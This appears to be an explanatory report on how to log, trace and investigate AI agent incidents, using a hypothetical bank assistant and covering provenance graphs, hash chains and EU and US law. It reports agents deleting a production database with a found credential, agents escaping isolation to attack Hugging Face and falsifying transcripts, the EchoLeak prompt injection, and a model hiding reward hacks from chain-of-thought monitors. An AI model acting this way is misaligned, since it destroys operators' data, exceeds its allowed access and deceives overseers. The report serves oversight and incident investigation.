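- **Steps feed into each other.** If BankGPT misreads a payslip at step 3, the error becomes part of the input to every later step.
- **Tools change things.** An investigator who replays the run with live tools would submit a second application. A safe replay has to feed the model the tools' saved responses instead.
- **Memory lasts between runs.** If the note from March contains the wrong income, the cause lies in an earlier conversation.
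- **Sub-agents have their own inputs.** BankGPT's transcript may include only the sub-agent's final summary.
- **Authority passes along a chain.** The customer asked for something, the bank set the rules, BankGPT gave orders to the sub-agent, and the lending software accepted the application.

### How PROV-AGENT extends the graph

W3C PROV has no specific classes for prompts or model calls, so Souza and colleagues added them in PROV-AGENT. An *AIAgent* is a kind of PROV agent. Its activities include tool runs, called *AgentTool*, and model calls, called *AIModelInvocation*. Each model call uses a *Prompt* and an *AIModel* and generates a response. If the response influences a tool run, *wasInformedBy* links the tool run to the model call.

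The same graph also includes ordinary workflow tasks. Some agent software already saves prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow, so a reader cannot trace an agent's decision to the programs that used it.

Souza and colleagues extended an open-source program called Flowcept to capture the data. A developer adds one line above the code for each tool, and Flowcept records the inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves the prompt, response, model name and provider, and settings such as temperature.

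The demonstration imitated a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part layer by layer. After each layer, a physics model simulates the options for the next one, another program scores them, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice goes into the prompt for the next, so one mistake can affect thousands of layers.

Souza and colleagues showed that the graph could answer five kinds of query. A user could trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, see the options and reasoning behind the choice for layer 2, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, follow a decision's influence on later layers, and find both the source and the spread of an error. The graph does not detect errors, so someone first has to notice that a decision is wrong.

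The evaluation was preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and the paper gives no figures for how much the recording slows a run or how large the graph becomes. The software stores only an ID and a name for each agent, although the data model can also hold versions and configuration. At the bank, two runs under the same agent ID could have had different tools, and these records would not show the difference.

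### Influence is not support

A graph of this kind connects a payslip to the application that followed it, but does not establish that the payslip justified the application. This distinction is central to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents. They define nine relations:

| Relation | Example at the bank | Counterpart in PROV |
|---|---|---|
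| Use | The sub-agent's calculation used the payslip | The same |
| Generate | The calculation generated a score | The same |
| Derive | A summary restates the payslip's contents | The same |
| Depend-on | A different payslip would have changed the amount on the application | A stricter form of usage |
| Trigger | The score caused the application step to run | A stricter form of communication between activities |
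| Update | A new income figure replaced the one in memory | A stricter form of revision |
| Invalidate | A letter from the employer made the March note unreliable, though the note still exists | A modified form of invalidation |
| Support | The payslip shows the income that BankGPT stated | None |
| Contradict | The payslip shows a different income | None |

Most of the relations therefore map onto PROV. "Support" and "contradict" have no counterpart there because they require someone to compare the content of two items, whereas PROV describes how items came about. For example, the wrong note from March could have caused the application without supporting any true claim about the customer's income.

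Wang and colleagues also want each link labeled with its origin. Software can log that a step used a file, but a person or another model has to infer that the file supported a claim and, usually, that the agent would have acted differently without it. The weakest links rest on the agent's own statements, such as citations or stated reasons, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a note it never mentions. By this standard, the "reasoning" that PROV-AGENT retrieves for layer 2 is only what the model wrote about its choice, which may differ from what produced the choice.

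### What ordinary monitoring software records

Most companies are more likely to start with general monitoring tools than with a provenance graph. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such tools, represents a program's work as *spans*. Each span records one operation and how long it took, and OpenTelemetry's conventions standardize the names of the fields.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation's ID, the model requested, the model that responded, the sampling settings and the number of tokens. Each tool call has its own span, which records the tool's name and any error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise developers not to capture instructions, messages or model outputs by default, because these are often large and sensitive. Recording the data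 sent to a tool and the result it returns is also optional.

As of April 2026, an investigator of the unwanted mortgage application would have found the following:

| Question | Where OpenTelemetry puts the answer |
|---|---|
| When did BankGPT call the lending software? | The tool span |
| Which model responded? | A recommended field |
| What was in the application? | An optional field |
| Which documents did the search return? | An optional field |
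| Which of them did BankGPT rely on? | No field |
| Who authorised an application, and within what limits? | No field |
| Why did BankGPT submit it? | No field, though the optional messages may include a stated reason |

The conventions suit engineers who want to find slow or failing operations, but they leave out much of what a forum would ask about, so the bank would have to add custom fields for authority and evidence. The conventions may also change. They have moved to a separate repository, which the software company TrueFoundry describes as still in development.

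### Recording who delegated what to whom

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, by Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), focuses on the missing authority field. They describe five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. At the bank, an application could reach the lending software with a valid password and still have no traceable link to anything the customer requested. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate.

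The problem seems common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

The record needs an identifier for the agent. It should distinguish the product, such as "BankGPT", from the copy that ran for a particular customer, and each sub-agent needs its own identifier. Identifiers establish only who acted, so a delegation record must also include the task the person approved, the permitted operations, the time limit, and every transfer of authority from one agent to the next. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received.

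PROV can represent this chain of authority with the relation *actedOnBehalfOf*. Surapani and colleagues point out that reconstructing the chain means following these relations. But the relation alone does not record the limits of that authority. For example, "BankGPT acted on behalf of the customer" is true whether the customer asked for an estimate or an application.

Several proposals use digital signatures to make the chain of delegation verifiable. Under the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, the system records the person's authorisation when a session begins, and each agent then adds a signed record of its own delegation. Biscuit tokens let each agent that passes on a permission add restrictions but not remove any. These methods work only if every system in the chain takes part, which is difficult to arrange across companies.

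Even a complete signed chain does not prove that the person intended a particular result, because a model interpreted the request. In the mortgage case, the chain from the customer to the credit check could be complete even if the customer did not intend the check. Better cryptography would not help, but the bank could require BankGPT to ask the customer before it submits an application, and record the exact question and answer.

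### What an incident report should contain

Outsiders usually learn about an agent's failure from a news story or a voluntary report. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that these sources rarely contain enough information to identify the cause. They sort possible causes into three groups. *System factors*, such as training data or a faulty system prompt, come from how developers built the agent. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information available. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

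To tell these causes apart, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers put some information in every report and keep the rest for investigators who ask:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs without sensitive details | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, and settings that are not sensitive | Change logs and documentation of training and testing |
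| Tools | Name, version, and what the tool lets the agent do | Each attempted action, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The tool's state is easy to overlook. A transcript might contain the command "delete the old drafts" and the reply "done", but only lists of the files before and after the command would show what the agent deleted.

Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email could contain hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data, an attack known as *prompt injection*. They could tell from public information that Copilot's software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would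 need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.

The example illustrates the scheme but does not test whether investigators reach better conclusions when they have all this information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the purpose of incident reports, and therefore the information they need, as an open question.

### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers relied on, and the backups stored with it. It did this with one call to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

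AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent used a token (a password for software) and that the company had not understood how much access the token gave. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's system did not require confirmation.

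The last column of this timeline marks the gap at each step by naming the record that would confirm or complete these accounts.

| When | What the accounts report | Record needed to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | A token with broad permissions is within the agent's reach | The token's creation record, with its permissions and owner |
| 24 April, afternoon | The agent begins a routine task in staging | The full transcript and configuration |
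| Soon after | It meets a credential mismatch | The error message, and everything the agent read next |
| Soon after | It uses the token to delete a storage volume, which takes nine seconds | Railway's log of the call, with the exact time |
| At the same time | The backups on that volume disappear too | A list of the volume's contents before and after |
| Afterwards | Crane asks for an explanation, and the agent lists safety rules it had broken | The rules as they stood in the prompt |
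| 25 April | Crane publishes an account | The original files behind it |
| Over about 30 hours | The company and its customers cope with an outage | Start and end times, and a count of the data lost and recovered |

Even the date of the deletion is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's report gives it as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. In a post dated 25 April, Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", so the 24th is more likely. A timestamp from Railway would confirm the date.

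The accounts also differ on the damage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the loss of months of consumer data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, but that full reconstruction would take weeks. The Verge says the data was eventually recovered. These reports may describe different stages of the recovery.

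The Verge warns readers to be sceptical of details that came from the chatbot. The agent's "confession", like Grok's account of its own instructions, is weak evidence of the cause, but an investigator can still check its claims. If the confession mentions a skipped test, for example, the transcript should show whether the agent ran one.

If the agent made the call through a general command-line tool and the company used OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log would show that the agent ran a command and how long it took, but not what the command was. PROV-AGENT could connect the command to the prompt and response before it if a developer had marked the tool. Ezell and colleagues would also ask how the agent gained access, for example through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, an account the agent created, or tools that need no credentials. In the PocketOS case, the agent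 instead used a credential it had found.

TechSpot reports that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. To assess that view, an investigator would need Railway's permission settings and storage layout as well as the agent's transcript.

Similar incidents followed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. In September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. It would be useful to record two short fields with every tool call: the environment it affects and an identifier for the credential it uses. The log should never contain the credential itself, since anyone who read the log could then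 use it.

### Fuller records for riskier actions

Agent records can become very large because software typically sends the model the whole history at every step. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. Saving the full input every time takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.5 million tokens, while saving only the new text takes 100,000. At four bytes per token and 100,000 runs a month, saving the full input takes about one terabyte a month, and saving only the new text takes 40 gigabytes.

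The smaller version works only if an investigator can correctly reassemble the full input at each step. If the software shortened the history at step 30, for example, the record has to include the shortened version. A hash of the full input at each step would take up little space and reveal any mistake in the reassembly.

Large provenance graphs are also slow to query. Surapani and colleagues note this problem for a run with dozens of tool calls, several sub-agents and thousands of retrieved documents. A delay of a few minutes is acceptable in an investigation, but not in a control that checks each action before allowing it. For sensitive data and large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and keeping only a reference in the span, which also lets a company restrict who can read the content.

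Several of these works propose more extensive record-keeping when the stakes are higher. Surapani and colleagues suggest full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Wang and colleagues think checking claims afterwards may be enough for a low-risk system that answers questions from documents, but high-impact tool use may require tracking the source of each value as the agent runs. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases.

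This is reasonable, but somebody has to judge the risk in advance, and PocketOS's agent was on a routine task in a test environment. It would be better to judge risk by the most damaging thing the agent's credentials allow, whatever its task. Even then, a step that looks harmless, such as opening the file that contained a token, may be the one that explains a disaster. The bank should therefore keep the complete record of every run for a short period, and keep all of it for longer if any call changed or deleted important data.

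A short retention period must still be long enough for problems to emerge. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some business customers could arrange for no storage. The complaint about BankGPT's advice arrived months after the conversation. For runs that submit mortgage applications, the bank would need to keep its own copy for years.

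It should also write each entry before the tool call runs, add the result afterwards, and store the log where the agent cannot reach it. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, and a log on the same volume would have been deleted too.

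## How can investigators tell whether a record is complete and true?

Even when an agent's log is stored where the agent cannot alter it, an investigator needs to know whether anyone else has edited it, whether it covers everything the agent did, and whether its entries were true when written. Cryptography can expose later edits, but it does little to reveal events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start.

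### How a hash chain works

The ledger that Ojewale and colleagues built is a hash chain. To add an entry, the software joins the new text to the hash of the entry before it and computes a hash of the two together:

new hash = H(new entry, previous hash)

H is the hash function. This table shows four entries that the mortgage bank's ledger might contain, with made-up hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

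| Entry | Original hash | Correct hash after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The product owner approves template 15 | a41f | a41f |
| 2. An engineer installs template 15 for all web customers | 7c09 | 52da |
| 3. BankGPT answers the customer | e35b | 08b7 |
| 4. The customer applies for the mortgage | 19d2 | c66e |

Suppose that after the complaint the engineer changes "all web customers" in entry 2 to "test accounts only", so that template 15 seems to have had nothing to do with the advice. The new text has the hash 52da, but the ledger still contains 7c09, and a checking program reports the mismatch. If the engineer replaces the stored hash with 52da, entry 3 fails the check, because its own hash covers the old value. Correcting entry 3 makes entry 4 fail, and so on through every later entry.

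But the engineer can then recompute the whole chain. This takes no secret key and very little time, and the result passes every check. The only trace is that the latest hash changes from 19d2 to c66e, which nobody will notice unless someone else has a copy of the old one. Cutting entry 4 off the end also leaves a valid chain.

Other failures leave no trace in the hashes. If an engineer installs a template without going through the ledger, the ledger has no entry for it and every link is still intact. If the engineer typed the product owner's name into entry 1 without asking them, the chain preserves the false approval.

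### Stores, witnesses and hardware

Three other tools cover some of these gaps. An *append-only store* accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones, often until a set date. Its reliability depends on who controls it, because an administrator may be able to close the account or send the log somewhere else. The Good Laboratory Practice rule that people with an interest in the data should not be administrators applies here too.

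An *outside witness* is an organisation that regularly receives the latest hash and keeps it with a date. The witness learns nothing about the bank's customers, because the hash does not reveal the entries. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the notices section of The New York Times, so that anyone with an old newspaper could check its records. If the bank sends the witness a hash every midnight, the engineer has only until then to rewrite the day's entries undetected. An investigator should get the hash directly from the witness, because a bank that has rebuilt its chain could also supply a false hash.

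*Hardware attestation* runs the logging program inside a trusted execution environment, which can also certify which model ran. This protected area holds the program's signing key, and the chip certifies which program is running. An engineer with a text editor could not produce a validly signed entry. But if the customer typed a false income, the program would still sign it, much as Nikon's camera signed a fabricated picture.

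| Problem | Hash chain alone | Append-only store | Chain with outside witness | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters an old entry | Detects it, unless they rebuild the chain | Prevents it, unless they control the store | Detects it, if the witness already had a hash covering it | Detects it |
| Someone cuts off the latest entries | Misses it | Prevents it, unless they control the store | Detects it, if the witness already had a hash covering them | May miss it |
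| An event never reaches the log | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| An entry is false when written | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches some cases, such as a forged program name |

Investigators can find missing entries by comparing a log with a count that somebody else keeps. If a model's provider bills a bank for 1,204,310 requests in March and the bank's log contains 1,204,290, the bank has to explain the other 20. They may be harmless retries after a network fault, but investigators could not have spotted the difference from the log alone.

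### A test of records: the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack.

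OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site over three visits. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the weaknesses of its evidence in detail, which makes it a good test of what such records can support.

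The team's two main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the transcript for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and traced a quarter of them. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

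With the larger set, the team found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because the sample was small, the 93 exact matches are consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Some activity had disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts seemed to end too early. In three cases, a message appeared on the board 0.5 to 3.5 hours after its likely author's transcript stopped.

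Other investigators should copy this method, because it tests a set of transcripts without relying on whoever selected them. But it could not reveal an agent that had never posted on the board, and agents also communicated in other places. The method also depended on the board being intact. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in changing or deleting messages and thought it unlikely that they had, but could not rule it out.

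The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. OpenAI said it could not recover the action times with the time and computing power available. The team therefore estimated them by finding moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spacing the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, the estimate for step 60 would be 10:10.

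OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to check the estimates, and METR found them quite accurate in most cases. However, one slow step can shift the estimates for the steps around it. That error may not matter in a history of several days, but it would matter at the mortgage bank if an investigator had to decide whether BankGPT submitted an application just before or just after the customer agreed to it. Recording the time of every action would have avoided the problem.

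**False entries.** METR found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. Agents could also edit some log files in their own environments, but this did not affect the transcripts METR used, because a separate mechanism had produced them.

The team of three could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long, and even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time reading. The team gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but made mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

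GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have detected them. METR concluded that it understood this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, though the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Future investigators could reduce the risk by having a model from another developer repeat the main searches, and by planting known events in the transcripts to see how many the tools find.

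OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded message boards that agents had used in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

METR's report begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is good practice, since readers cannot judge the importance of a passage they haven't seen. But METR was there by invitation, and it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

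### Does written reasoning show why a model acted?

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. In the Hugging Face case, this reasoning was often frank. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." METR concluded from such passages that agents had recognised the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. Server logs could have shown what the agents did, but not that they had recognised this.

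METR also searched for agents that planned to doctor their reasoning to fool the program scoring them, and found none. It is not sure why, but suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought.

An accident at Google showed what such training can do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to score well without properly doing the task, also known as a *reward hack*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

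| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but its solutions suggested it was taking more shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It was a small run that did not contribute to any product, so the same percentages may not apply elsewhere.

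Even at the start of the run, the reasoning omitted about one in nine of the model's shortcuts. An investigator should therefore never treat reasoning that mentions no shortcut as proof that the model didn't take one. The result also gives the mortgage bank a reason to ask its provider whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning. Without that information, the bank cannot tell whether a chain of thought shows no bad conduct because the model behaved well or because training discouraged it from mentioning bad conduct.

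Researchers can also test a model's reasoning under controlled conditions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of test. In one type, based on *interventions*, researchers change something in the model's input and check whether a reader of the reasoning could identify the effect on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the same work, reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Guan and colleagues warn that new training methods, different data or larger models could remove this advantage.

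More recent reports are less encouraging. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Investigators would need the reasoning most in those cases. If BankGPT transferred a customer's entire savings to a stranger, the transfer alone would show that something was wrong. But if it steered customers towards a slightly worse mortgage, each recommendation might look normal, and only the reasoning could reveal why BankGPT kept recommending that mortgage.

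Some newer models also write down less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers say this of OpenAI's Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "our ability to rely on [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". A transcript from such a model could be complete, with nothing removed, and still contain little about why the model acted.

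Investigators should therefore treat written reasoning like a statement from a witness who may be mistaken or leave things out. It can suggest explanations, and investigators should take any admission of a shortcut seriously, but they should test the reasoning where possible. If BankGPT writes that it made a recommendation because the customer's income was high, but it makes the same recommendation when rerun with a lower income, income probably did not determine the recommendation.

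### Comparing records that different people keep

The strongest evidence in the Hugging Face case came from comparing information from two companies. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company.

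OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists three matches with Hugging Face's findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. Some credentials that the agents used had been publicly exposed on the internet, so two attackers could have found the same ones. The network name of an internal OpenAI system was much harder to explain that way.

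These matches were persuasive because the companies had collected their evidence separately. The agreement between METR's report and OpenAI's is weaker support, since both relied on OpenAI's data and METR's findings partly informed OpenAI's account. Hugging Face provided a better, outside check on METR's timeline. It reported cutting off the attackers' access on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then.

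A victim's records can also be incomplete or wrong. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, so its reconstruction may contain the sort of errors METR found in its own AI analysis. OpenAI's agents had also gained full control of at least one Hugging Face production server, so they could have altered or deleted any log stored only there, even though it belonged to another company.

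The mortgage bank can apply this to the unwanted application that BankGPT submitted. For each claim in the transcript, it should look for a record from a system that BankGPT cannot write to:

| Claim in the transcript | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|
| BankGPT submitted one application, for a certain amount | The lending software's own log of what it received |
| It did so at 11:31 | The clock on the server that received the application |
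| A named model made the decision | The provider's log for that request number |
| The customer agreed to a credit check | The confirmation screen's own log, and any message the customer received |
| A loan officer approved the application | The approval system's entry under the officer's own login |
| BankGPT acted because the customer had asked it to | No direct record; the bank can only rerun the conversation with a different request |

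BankGPT will influence some of these records, because the lending software can log only the application it receives from BankGPT. The lending software still needs to write the entry itself, and BankGPT must not have permission to change it afterwards. A log that only stores BankGPT's message "application submitted" would repeat BankGPT's claim without confirming it.

The bank should compare the records in both directions. It can look up each application from the transcripts in the lending software to find actions that BankGPT reported but never carried out, then do the reverse to find actions that the transcripts omit. Both searches need a shared request number, since the two systems' clocks may differ by a few seconds and two customers may apply for the same amount.

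The customer may hold the most independent record, such as a saved copy of the chat. Customers can alter screenshots, but the bank can test the customer's version if its ledger includes the text of each chat. It would replace its own entry with the customer's text, recompute the chain and compare the result with the hash it lodged with a witness that night. A match would settle what the assistant had written, but a mismatch would prove little because even one extra space in the copied text would change the hash.

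## Which records does the law require, and who may see them?

The bank can check the customer's copy of the chat against its ledger only if it still has the ledger entry. Some laws require organisations to keep such records, others require them to delete personal data they no longer need, and a court can order them to stop deleting it.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for *high-risk* systems. National Law Review lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. If the mortgage bank operates in the EU, the affordability score that determines whether a customer sees a loan officer would probably count as high-risk, although a chatbot that only explained products might not.

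The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the article does not mention the model version, system prompt, retrieved documents or approvals. It sets no standard for timestamps or protection against tampering. It requires only that the system be able to record events, whereas the OECD's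 laboratory guidance requires the audit trail to stay switched on.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Six months is short compared with the term of a mortgage. A bank could also argue that logs on its model provider's servers are not under its control.

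None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs, which record inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, would not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check or decide something. The paper proposes also logging each transfer of authority, each point of human oversight, attempts to correct a misunderstanding, and who was responsible for the final decision. These records would be useful, but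 Article 12 does not mention them, so a bank would not have to keep them unless a regulator or court accepted the paper's broad reading.

### The standards that are meant to fill the gaps

Two unfinished standards should make the duty more specific. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard for AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. The second, prEN 18229-1, is a European draft that builds on the first and maps its requirements to the AI Act. If the EU cites the finished European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

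CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, largely lets the organisation choose which events to log, but the choice must be based on risk. According to the text, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". They must still explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, which must also cover the accuracy of any timestamps and what happens when the log's memory is full. An investigator could therefore at least find out why an event was missing from the log.

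*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes three triggers for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Much of the information to log concerns errors, such as the error code, its severity, any retries and the recovery steps. These details suit software that crashes, but BankGPT's bad advice would have produced no error code, so the bank itself would have to define unsuitable advice as an event to log.

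CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft of May 2026, comes closer to what an investigator needs. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from its logs to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which could cover a loan officer's review that never took place. Where harm would be irreversible, companies must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better rule than a fixed six months, but companies have to predict how long harm will take to appear. CEN expects to publish the standard in May 2027.

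### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents* to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template to help providers apply it (*AI Act*, 2025). A single unsuitable mortgage recommendation would probably not qualify, but a score that discriminated against an ethnic group could.

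Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a later chapter, but it probably has little effect until those sections apply, because they contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

California and New York regulate a different group, the developers of *frontier models*, which are the general-purpose models that use the most computation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, the New York law closely resembles California's but has a shorter deadline.

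| | EU, Article 73 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What they report | The serious incidents described above | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and certain deception of the developer by a model | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruption | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
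| Underlying records | Six-month minimum for logs | No express duty to keep an incident's logs or transcripts | No express duty to keep an incident's logs or transcripts |

A California incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law also requires large developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. But an official who asked for the transcripts a month after receiving a report might still find that the company had deleted them under its normal schedule.

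It is also unclear whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would meet California's definition. Nobody was injured, and lawyers could argue over each of the conditions for deception by a model, which counts only if it subverts the developer's own controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The American laws would do well to copy this rule. If engineers at the bank tested fixes on the live assistant, they could destroy the evidence of what was wrong with it. They should save the whole configuration first and experiment on a copy.

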